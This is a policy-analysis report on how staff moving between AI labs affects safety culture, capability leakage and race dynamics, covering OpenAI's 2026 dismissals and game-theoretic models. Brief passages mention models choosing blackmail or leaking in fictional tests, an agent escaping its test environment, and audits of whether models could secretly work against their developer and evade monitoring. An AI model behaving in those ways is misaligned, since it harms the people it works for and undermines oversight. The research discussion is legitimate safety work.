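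It matters a great deal to a lab whether newcomers drop a safety practice because they lack the resources for it or because they no longer value it. A tester who stopped rerunning suspicious evaluations for lack of computing time will start again once someone provides it, unless they have also come to see reruns as fussy.

Working beside a good colleague can make people perform worse. Healthcare Economist cites research in which emergency department doctors did worse when they worked beside a faster or better colleague.

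### Financial advisers whose firms merged

Studies of fraud come closer to showing whether newcomers change their colleagues. After regulators expelled Stratton Oakmont, an investment firm notorious for fraud, from the industry, many of its advisers found work elsewhere. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) reports that these advisers' new co-workers soon began to commit similar frauds.

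This apparent influence could instead be sorting, since a firm willing to hire from Stratton Oakmont may already have employed people inclined to cheat. Gerken calls this the "birds of a feather" explanation in the University of Kentucky's *Gatton prof finds financial fraud can be contagious*.

Dimmock and colleagues got around this problem by studying mergers between firms that each had many branches. Ordinary advisers don't choose whom their firm merges with. After a merger, an adviser in one branch might start working beside someone with a record of misconduct, while an adviser in another branch of the same firm did not. Comparing branches within one merged firm removes the effects of firm-wide changes, such as a new policy on complaints.

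*Is Fraud Contagious?* found that financial advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if they gained a co-worker with a record of it. If each case leads directly to 0.37 more, one initial case produces a total of 1 + 0.37 + 0.37² + …, or about 1.59 cases. The published version adds that the effect was stronger between co-workers of similar backgrounds, which suggests that advisers learned from the people they talked to.

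So newcomers can change their colleagues, even without authority over them, but the change may be mostly for the worse. In a summary for the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers write that honest employees rarely prompt dishonest ones to behave better, and that bad behaviour seems easier to learn from co-workers than good.

If the same is true of AI labs, a careless hire harms a careful lab more than a careful hire helps a careless one. The earlier example assumed that Alder's score would rise from 8 to 10 when it hired Cedar's safety staff, but the score might fall if they brought Cedar's habits with them.

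I would not rely heavily on this comparison, because an adviser who sells a client an unsuitable product earns a commission, whereas a tester who skips a check saves a few hours at most. The study could also count only reported misconduct. But at least one AI merger, Google's combination of Google Brain with DeepMind, also gave many researchers colleagues they hadn't chosen. Google could check whether teams that gained safety-minded members began to work differently.

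### Firms that hire people with misconduct records

The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found another job in the industry within a year. Those who were rehired tended to join firms whose existing staff had worse records than average.

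Strict firms dismiss offenders and tolerant firms hire them, so the two kinds of firm become more different through sorting, even if nobody influences anybody else. The same pattern held when a firm dissolved and all of its advisers had to look for work, regardless of their records.

Customers help keep firms that tolerate misconduct in business. Misconduct was concentrated in firms that served ordinary households, and in counties with many elderly people and low levels of education, where clients were probably less likely to notice it. Other firms used a clean reputation to attract more knowledgeable investors. Similarly, an AI lab whose customers never ask about safety can stay in business without researchers who would insist on it.

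Advisers also have a kind of bargaining power that safety researchers lack. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) reports that a large share of the money an adviser manages follows them to a new firm, which gives a firm a reason to put up with someone it might otherwise dismiss. Safety researchers bring no customers, and the researchers with comparable power at an AI lab are those who can make its next model better than its rivals'.

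Sorting and influence can also reinforce each other. If careful people gather at Anthropic and then strengthen each other's habits, the gap between Anthropic and the least careful labs will grow even though newcomers influence their colleagues.

### College presidents and hospital chief executives

Cardiologists and financial advisers mostly work under rules that other people set. Someone who runs an organisation should find it easier to change.

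Matthew Kraatz and James Moore tested this on American liberal arts colleges in *Executive Migration and Institutional Change* (2002). These colleges traditionally taught subjects such as history and physics. In the 1970s and 1980s many added professional programmes such as business, which some staff saw as a betrayal of the college's purpose. Kraatz and Moore found that presidents who came from other colleges helped the programmes spread. They suggested that these presidents brought practical knowledge and new assumptions, and weakened the values that had kept the programmes out.

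A weakness of the study is that trustees choose the president, and trustees who already want a business programme will look for someone who has run one. The new president then carries out a change that was coming anyway. The same problem arises when studying AI labs, because a lab that hires a well-known head of safety may have already decided to become more careful.

Business programmes also attracted fee-paying students, so the presidents were pushing for changes that helped the college financially. A head of safety often has to push for changes that go against the organisation's financial interests. The presidents' success is therefore better evidence that newcomers can make an organisation more commercial than that they can make it more cautious.

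*The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (2019), by Katharina Janke, Carol Propper and Raffaella Sadun, is the closest study to a test of patient safety. Public hospitals in England paid some chief executives much more than others, as if they expected them to achieve more, but the study found little evidence that who was in charge affected how the hospitals ran or what happened to patients.

These results may be compatible. A college president can start a business programme with the trustees' approval and some money, but a hospital chief executive can reduce patient deaths only if thousands of nurses and doctors do many small things differently. A head of preparedness at an AI lab can probably add a test to the release process fairly quickly, as a president adds a programme. Getting engineers to speak up when a result bothers them is closer to the hospital executives' task.

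### Moving alone or with a team

People who move alone may lose some of their skill as well as their influence. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda followed star analysts at investment banks in *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008). When the analysts changed employers, their performance dropped at once and stayed lower for at least five years. The drop was largest for those who moved without colleagues and for those who joined weaker firms. Analysts who moved to stronger firms had no significant drop.

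This weakens the case for sending a star researcher to the least careful lab to improve its safety. The researcher would be moving alone to a place with few safety staff and poor tools, the kind of move that hurt the analysts' performance most.

Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano found a similar result among heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital. The more operations a surgeon had recently done at a hospital, the better that surgeon's patients there fared, but operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. Part of a surgeon's performance apparently depends on knowing the local team and equipment.

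A group can also shift a norm that one person can't. In an online experiment published in 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues had groups of 20 to 30 people settle on a name for a face in a photograph. They then added people who insisted on a different name. The rest of the group switched when these people made up about a quarter of it, and usually didn't when there were fewer. Nobody lost anything by switching, so changing a habit that delays a product would probably take more than a quarter. Still, the result suggests that three newcomers might change the norms of a team of twelve but would have little effect if spread across a company of several thousand.

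Anthropic's founders had all the advantages identified in these studies. They left OpenAI together, controlled the new company's budget and had no established culture to overcome. The navy veterans who built up the nuclear industry's institute were in a similar position. We can't infer much from either example about a researcher who joins an existing lab, where other people control the budget.

### Leike at OpenAI

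Jan Leike is the best-documented case of a senior safety researcher in that position. He co-led a group to which the company had publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023.

When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This is his side of a dispute, but Altman didn't contradict it in his reply, and agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

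Leike had seniority, a team and, for a while, public support, but his group depended on other people for computing power. His title and the promise of computing power were apparently not enough once the leaders had other priorities.

He also didn't adopt the culture he objected to. He left after about three years, a third possibility that the usual question of whether newcomers change a culture or adopt it leaves out. If the least persuadable people quit, the lab will seem to have converted those who remain, even if none of them has changed their mind.

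Other cases at OpenAI also suggest that safety leaders have only as much power as those above them allow. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, published by Obsolete, quotes an anonymous former senior employee as saying that Aleksander Madry, the first head of preparedness, was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". That is one person's judgement, but OpenAI's later decision to move him to other work is public. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke up the preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies. If the report is right, Madry's successor, Dylan Scandinaro, fared little better.

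In September 2026 Paul Christiano returned to OpenAI at a higher level, as a director of the foundation that controls the company. He had left years earlier to found the organisation that METR grew out of. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website critical of OpenAI, points out that he is one of 11 directors, and one of only two who don't sit on the company's board. It suggests that the appointment was mainly for publicity. A director can question a chief executive in a way that a researcher can't, but doesn't decide who gets computing time or who keeps their job.

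### The dismissals of October 2026

About three weeks after Christiano's appointment, news broke that OpenAI had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked for outside evaluators before joining OpenAI, so their case is relevant to what happens when people bring an evaluator's habits into a lab.

At Anthropic, Korbak had worked on training models to be honest, and at Britain's AISI he had worked on safety cases and ways to control AI systems, according to MATS's *Tomek Korbak*. Wang had been an intern at OpenAI in 2019, then led a team at AISI and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception. The details about Wang and Balesni come from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter that the three published on 8 October.

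They had some influence while they were there. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, so she and, through her, AISI are a more likely source than Scandinaro for the safety-case proposal OpenAI published in late September. The letter also credits her with the term "pacing", which became popular through the *Pacing the Frontier* petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed. The safety-case work continued after she left, and in November OpenAI described its new outside assessments as a complement to it.

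The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It gave no details and didn't connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face breach.

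On 9 October OpenAI said in a further statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Each researcher described a different reason. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the breach, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR.

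Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the executive had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. Messages from both accounts appeared in one inbox, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

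Balesni had been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people or other models can check it for signs of bad intentions. Korbak and colleagues had started a joint paper on this before they joined OpenAI. According to the letter, Balesni discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

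They also denied leaking to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about a technique that might make OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They said the article damaged their own efforts. OpenAI hasn't publicly accused them of that leak.

### Evaluators' habits and company rules

The disputes could be read as a clash of cultures. People who work for an evaluator spend much of their time exchanging detailed findings with other organisations, whereas a company with rivals treats the same findings as commercial secrets. Two of the three disputes concerned contact with outsiders, and the letter includes an admission that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. People used to sharing findings could easily have shared more than their managers wanted.

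But there are good reasons to doubt this explanation. The complaint against Wang concerned an inbox, which has nothing to do with how evaluators work. Evaluators also handle labs' secrets under strict agreements, so former evaluators may be more careful with confidential information than other staff. Korbak had also spent time at Anthropic, where he would have dealt with confidential work every day.

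In their letter, Korbak and colleagues describe open discussion with outside safety groups as OpenAI's own tradition and say they followed the norms at the time. If they are right, they had adopted the company's culture and its managers then changed it. OpenAI says its policies were clear and the three broke them.

An earlier dismissal suggests that OpenAI staff may not always have been able to share information with outsiders without risking their jobs. In 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Leike's group, for allegedly leaking information. He said that he had only sent a document on safety planning to three outside researchers for comments. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner also said that he had received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about security, and that interviewers had asked him about his group's loyalty to the company. OpenAI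 denied firing him for raising concerns with the board.

That same year, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported. So disagreement about what staff may tell outsiders began at least two years before Korbak and colleagues lost their jobs.

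Outsiders can't settle who is right about the 2026 dismissals. OpenAI has published neither the findings of its investigation nor the policies it says the three broke, and nobody outside has seen what Korbak sent to METR. Most importantly, outsiders can't compare the three with other staff. Their background, or a dislike of them, might have mattered if colleagues who had never worked for an evaluator shared just as much and kept their jobs, but probably didn't if OpenAI has fired such colleagues for the same thing.

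Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the dismissals as an argument against self-policing, though he works with AI whistleblowers and can't be considered neutral. Nolan's conclusion is mostly right but slightly too strong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came from three researchers who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it pointed out. The public did learn a good deal, but only because OpenAI had let METR in.

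The dismissals may have changed the culture more than the researchers' work did. Korbak and colleagues feared that staff had become afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be dismissed next. This is plausible, since people learn what a company tolerates partly by watching whom it fires, but nobody has published evidence of it. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's safety staff that repeated questions asked before October would test this better than either side's statements.

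### OpenAI's new terms for outsiders

Korbak and colleagues had asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside assessors, and to set out clearly how staff may work with them. In November OpenAI partly met both requests. It published terms for its assessors, including rules on conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. METR kept its role, despite the fear expressed in the letter that the dismissals would become an excuse to end its work there.

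Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish anything based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. An employee in Korbak's position now has a clearer idea of how an assessor will handle what they say, but the public is less likely to hear it.

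Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme but argues that it falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Other researchers made the same complaint to NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months to check whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Balesni, one of Apollo's founding members, had worked on a similar problem as an OpenAI employee. Unlike him, the six arrive together, remain employed by Apollo and have a written right to publish. They still have no control over OpenAI's budget, and they depend on its leaders for access, as he did.

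## How much capability knowledge travels too, and the net effect on risk

A new hire who makes a lab more careful may also make it faster, because many safety researchers know how to build powerful models. A single method can also improve both safety and capabilities. Researchers developed RLHF to make models do what people asked, and the same training made chatbots good enough to sell.

People are just as hard to classify. John Schulman, who went to Anthropic to work on alignment, was lead author on the paper that introduced PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Even if Anthropic gave him only alignment work, he could still notice why a colleague's training run was failing.

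### Whether safety researchers sped up the race

Some people who worry about AI risk accuse OpenAI's early safety researchers of helping to start the race they feared. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, responded to part of this criticism in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, written soon after ChatGPT came out. He argued that researchers need simple alignment methods to work before they can test harder ones such as debate, and that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. He thought training a model to imitate good dialogues would have worked nearly as well as RLHF. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

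A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Christiano pointed out that the underlying model had also improved a lot. The critic left out DeepMind's Sparrow, but this doesn't help Christiano's case much, because his former colleague Geoffrey Irving had worked on it.

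The critic guessed that ChatGPT had brought powerful AI 8 to 16 weeks closer and attributed at least half of that to RLHF, or at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano guessed 1 to 4 weeks for the whole ChatGPT release. The critic was more worried that Microsoft and Google were now racing each other, an effect that is hard to express in weeks.

Later events support each of them in part. The critic cited Microsoft's first Bing chatbot as commercially unviable because it behaved so badly in early 2023. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, imitation was a poor substitute. But Meta's Llama 2 suggests that other companies would have adopted RLHF eventually, though perhaps much later without ChatGPT's example.

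Christiano thought a better argument against safety researchers was that they had helped to train large language models in the first place. Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic co-wrote a paper showing that language models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters. Defenders of this work argued that somebody else would soon have done it, and that careful people should get there first. But according to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Google's leaders didn't commit to very large language models until ChatGPT frightened them. The claim that others would soon have done the work is therefore weaker for GPT-3 than for RLHF.

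Hao also describes the clearest known case of a safety researcher taking capability knowledge to another lab. Irving joined DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo, brought from OpenAI, arguing for larger language models. But by Hao's account, DeepMind put more resources into them because of GPT-3, so OpenAI's success seems to have influenced DeepMind more than Irving's advice did.

### Safety scores that track capability

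If a lab's safety scores improve after it hires alignment researchers, the cause may simply be a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this could happen. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into one capability score per model, weighting the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%). Then they ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched.

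A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
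| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the top four correlate with capability at least as strongly as those tests do with one another. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a company presents such gains as progress on safety. They found that tests of what a model knows about ethics tracked capability, while tests of how it behaves did not, though they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

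These results are less damaging to alignment research than they look. Researchers use QuALITY's hard questions to test scalable oversight methods, and a stronger model will answer more of them correctly whether or not the method works. A correlation across models also can't show what happens when a lab applies a particular safety technique to one model.

Newer studies, mostly of agents, have more mixed results. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. Models' accuracy across safe and unsafe records correlated strongly with their general knowledge (0.71 on a scale from −1 to 1), but their ability to recognize safe records hardly did (0.16). A more serious problem is that, on the benchmark's headline measure,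 a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

On a separate test, more knowledgeable models were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. Wang and colleagues also show why small samples call for caution, since what looked like a clear trade-off between two of the benchmarks with seven models disappeared with 18.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would predict. Some safety knowledge therefore reduces vulnerability in a way that general progress does not, and a new hire could bring it to a lab without making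 the lab's models much more capable.

### What a rival could use

Nobody has measured how much each kind of safety knowledge helps a competitor build stronger models. The order below, from least to most helpful, is a judgement based on the cases in this report.

| What the mover knows | How it could help a rival's capabilities |
|---|---|
| Lessons from incidents | Hardly at all, apart from avoiding interruptions |
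| Test design | A little, since a test with clear right answers can double as training material |
| Safeguards and monitoring | Somewhat, by letting the lab release models it would otherwise hold back |
| Training methods | A lot, because the same methods make models more useful |
| Results of large unpublished experiments | Most of all, by showing where to spend computing power |

The lesson of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach is to monitor agents during tests even when they seem weak. A rival that learns this won't learn how to build a better agent from it, but it might avoid a similar breach and a halt in its own training, which could still save it some time.

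A tester who changes labs may remember both how to design a test and how an unreleased model scored on it, and the score is much more sensitive than the design.

Safety staff probably carry only a small part of the capability knowledge that moves between labs. Kokotajlo counted about 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI before the departures, and ordinary engineers also move between labs. The main exceptions among safety staff are people like Schulman, who know the core training methods as well as anyone.

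### An illustrative break-even case

Suppose a lab releases a model every six months, and each has a 2% chance of causing a serious failure. The yearly risk is about 4%. The lab hires a safety researcher from a rival, who cuts the risk per model by a share s but also shortens the time between models by a share c. The new yearly risk is roughly:

old risk × (1 − s) / (1 − c)

Hiring from another lab lowers a lab's yearly risk only if it cuts the risk per model by a larger percentage than it cuts the time between releases. Suppose a lab releases a model every six months and each carries a 2% risk, for a yearly risk of 4%. If new hires cut the risk per model by 20% and the time between releases by 10%, each model carries a 1.6% risk, but the lab releases one every 5.4 months, or about 2.2 a year. The yearly risk falls to about 3.6%. If the two percentages are swapped, it rises to 4.5%.

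These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real values of s and c. Hiring an experienced tester probably passes this test, because the tester brings little that would speed up training. The result is much less clear for an expert in reinforcement learning.

Yearly risk may also be the wrong measure. If the lab needs ten more models to reach superintelligence however fast it works, the chance of at least one serious failure along the way falls from 18.3% to 14.9%, whatever c is. But the lab gets there in four and a half years instead of five, so governments and other researchers have six months less to prepare.

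Losing preparation time could raise the risk of catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. Finishing one month earlier raises that chance to about 77%. A hire who sped up all three labs by a month would have to reduce the accumulated danger by about 6% to offset the increase.

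The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is the upper end of the range Gan considers. In Gan's analysis, labs speed up by spending more on research, so the result applies only roughly to labs that speed up by learning a rival's methods.

The formula also leaves out the source lab. If the researcher's old team becomes less careful after the departure, the industry's total risk can rise even when s is greater than c at the receiving lab. The formula doesn't account for either lab, or a third, changing its pace in response to the move.

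### Leads and rivals' secrets

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of how competitors react. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of precautions is the probability that it avoids disaster. Enmity measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

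When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. At full enmity, its level of precaution equals its lead over the runner-up, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.6 therefore gives a 40% chance of disaster. If someone moves from the leader to the runner-up and takes enough knowledge to halve that lead, the chance rises to 70%. A move the other way that extends the lead to 0.9 lowers it to 10%.

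This supports the argument for gathering talent at the leading lab, even if that lab is no more careful by nature than the others. But the model covers a single race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, while in reality a reckless lab in third place could also release a dangerous model.

Staff who move may also know how advanced their old employer's work is. Armstrong and colleagues found that such information usually increases the risk of disaster. For three teams at full enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance rises to 63% if every team knows all the teams' capabilities, because a close race tempts the leader to skimp on safety.

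The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time in response to each other. If the danger is high enough, both may hold back out of self-interest. This becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, they found that firms also need to trust each other to act rationally. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes.

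The difference comes mainly from what the teams can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions once, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. AI labs can respond to each other, so openness about capabilities could help them slow down. Staff moves are a poor way to create that openness, though, because they inform one rival privately and leave the other labs uncertain.

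### Spending safety on speed

Making safety easier to achieve can also encourage labs to take more risks. Robert Trager and four co-authors modelled this in 2022, and Modeling Cooperation, a group that studies AI competition, turned the model into a web app. In the model, a company chooses between safety and performance, and a safety breakthrough lets it have more of both. The company may use part of the gain to build a more powerful and riskier system than it would otherwise have built. Competition between companies can cancel out the entire safety benefit, and in rare cases total risk rises.

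The exception in this model is important for the safety floor. A company that cares little about safety may already be building the most powerful system it can. It can't respond to a safety improvement by going faster, so any improvement reduces its risk. A small improvement is therefore most likely to help at a careless lab such as Cedar. Managers at Alder, which has been holding back, may treat the same improvement as permission to go faster.

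This is a reason to send safety staff to the least careful lab, but only if they don't also teach it how to build better AI. In the model, the limit on performance is fixed. If new knowledge raises that limit, Modeling Cooperation expects a careless company to give up part of its safety gain after all, though probably less than a careful one would. An expert in training methods could therefore improve Cedar's safety much less than someone who mainly knows how to run tests.

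*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) also finds that helping the more careful developer can backfire. It studies what happens when one of several competitors gets cheaper inputs, such as subsidised computing power. This often improves safety if that developer is much more safety-conscious than the others, but can often do harm if it is only somewhat more careful. Hiring resembles a subsidy in that it also gives one competitor more resources.

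Gan's model suggests that labs might offset part of a safety gain by speeding up capability research. When safety research becomes 25% more productive in the model, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept their old pace. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Over the range of improvements Gan tried, this speedup cancelled 26% to 34% of the benefit.

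If the hiring lab in the break-even case used up a third of its safety gain in this way, s would effectively be 13.3% instead of 20%. The yearly risk would fall from 4% to about 3.9%, so the hire would still help, but only slightly. With c at 10%, the newcomer would have to cut the risk per model by 15% to break even.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a different reaction, in which faster progress on safety makes it easier for two firms to pace themselves, because the leader doesn't have to wait as long before it can safely move again. Which effect would be stronger among real labs is unknown.

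### Starting another lab

A researcher who leaves to start a new lab, rather than join an existing one, adds a competitor. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They find that as the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

When the number of AI firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even if they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources reduces the risk when the number of firms is below that level, because they put enough of the extra into safety, but increases the risk when it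 is above. If know-how works like other resources, staff moves that leave all the labs better informed would be safer in an industry with few labs than in one with many.

Gan also finds that the risk rises with the number of racing labs. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. On this reasoning, Anthropic's founders may have raised the risk more by creating another competitor than by taking OpenAI's methods with them.

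The founders could reply that these models treat all firms as alike, while they meant to build a more careful one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do find that a cautious new entrant can help, but they mean a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. Anthropic sells its models and trains some of the most capable ones in the world, so it is at best a partial example. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, whether competitors slow down depends on the size of the prize, and one lab's restraint achieves far less than a rule that binds everyone.

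Moves could also affect the race by changing how similar the labs are. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are alike, so moves that spread the same methods everywhere could add to this risk. So far, however, OpenAI and Anthropic have exchanged many researchers and still train their models' characters quite differently.

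Most of this work is mathematical, with little data on how people behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had human players choose between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. If managers react in the same way, gathering talent at Alder could make its rivals more reckless as they fall further behind. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this effect because it includes only the winner's precautions. But players in a game have far less to lose than a company that could cause a disaster.

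### Confidentiality terms

Labs could try to release safety knowledge without releasing capability knowledge. An employment contract might allow departing staff to tell anyone, including a new employer, how an incident happened, how testers discovered it and which safety tests gave misleading results. It could still forbid them to reveal training methods or the abilities of unreleased models. This would not require a new law, because a lab can waive its own confidentiality terms at any time.

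Existing legal exceptions are much narrower. In the United States, staff may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The EU's trade-secrets directive protects people who expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Neither exception covers a researcher who wants to warn a competitor that a popular test is unreliable.

Labs have a selfish reason to share more of their safety lessons. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them, so Alder benefits when Cedar becomes safer. Alder would also lose little by sharing lessons from incidents, since they are the least useful kind of knowledge for building stronger models. If Alder let its staff publish those lessons, Cedar could read them without hiring anyone.

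Deciding what belongs in each category is the difficult part. For example, a full account of how an agent escaped from a test may also reveal how the lab trained it. Someone who guesses wrong could be sued or lose their job. OpenAI and the three researchers it fired in October still disagree about what the company's rules allowed. A useful exception would therefore need a person or outside body that could quickly approve disclosures in advance. METR and Anthropic already negotiate redactions in much this way, but Anthropic has the final say on what to remove.

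Sharing everything might in theory work even better. Gan considers what would happen if every lab immediately published all its capability findings. No lab could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace they would choose together, and the race would take 69 months instead of 18. This doesn't show that leaks through hiring slow the race, because a new employee brings only some of one lab's knowledge to one rival, often months late, and labs can still get ahead. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who could read the published findings too.

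### Antitrust law

American antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to sharing safety knowledge than labs might fear. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and exchanging information about prices or product plans can be evidence of such an agreement. Sharing technical warnings is much less risky. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The same reasoning should apply to a description of how an AI agent broke out of its test environment, as long as the description leaves out launch dates and commercial plans.

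The law makes it difficult for labs to stop capability leakage by agreeing not to hire each other's staff. In 2010 the Justice Department made Google, Apple and four other technology companies end agreements not to approach each other's employees. A lab can still try to keep its own people by paying them more or treating them better.

Antitrust law is a more serious obstacle to slowing down together. Even if their motive was safety, labs that agreed to delay their models would be agreeing to offer customers less, which is close to what the law exists to prevent. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord avoids the antitrust problem by not limiting speed. It commits the companies to safety controls and audits, with no penalties. Gan expects the audits to reduce risk somewhat but not to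 slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up.

A law that set the same pace for every lab would not require the companies to agree, and it would remove much of the danger from capability leakage, because a lab that learned a rival's methods couldn't use them to exceed the limit. Fudenberg and Koh note that some critics expect such rules mainly to protect the profits of today's leading companies. Bueno de Mesquita thinks firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of whether it wants safety, protection from competitors or both.
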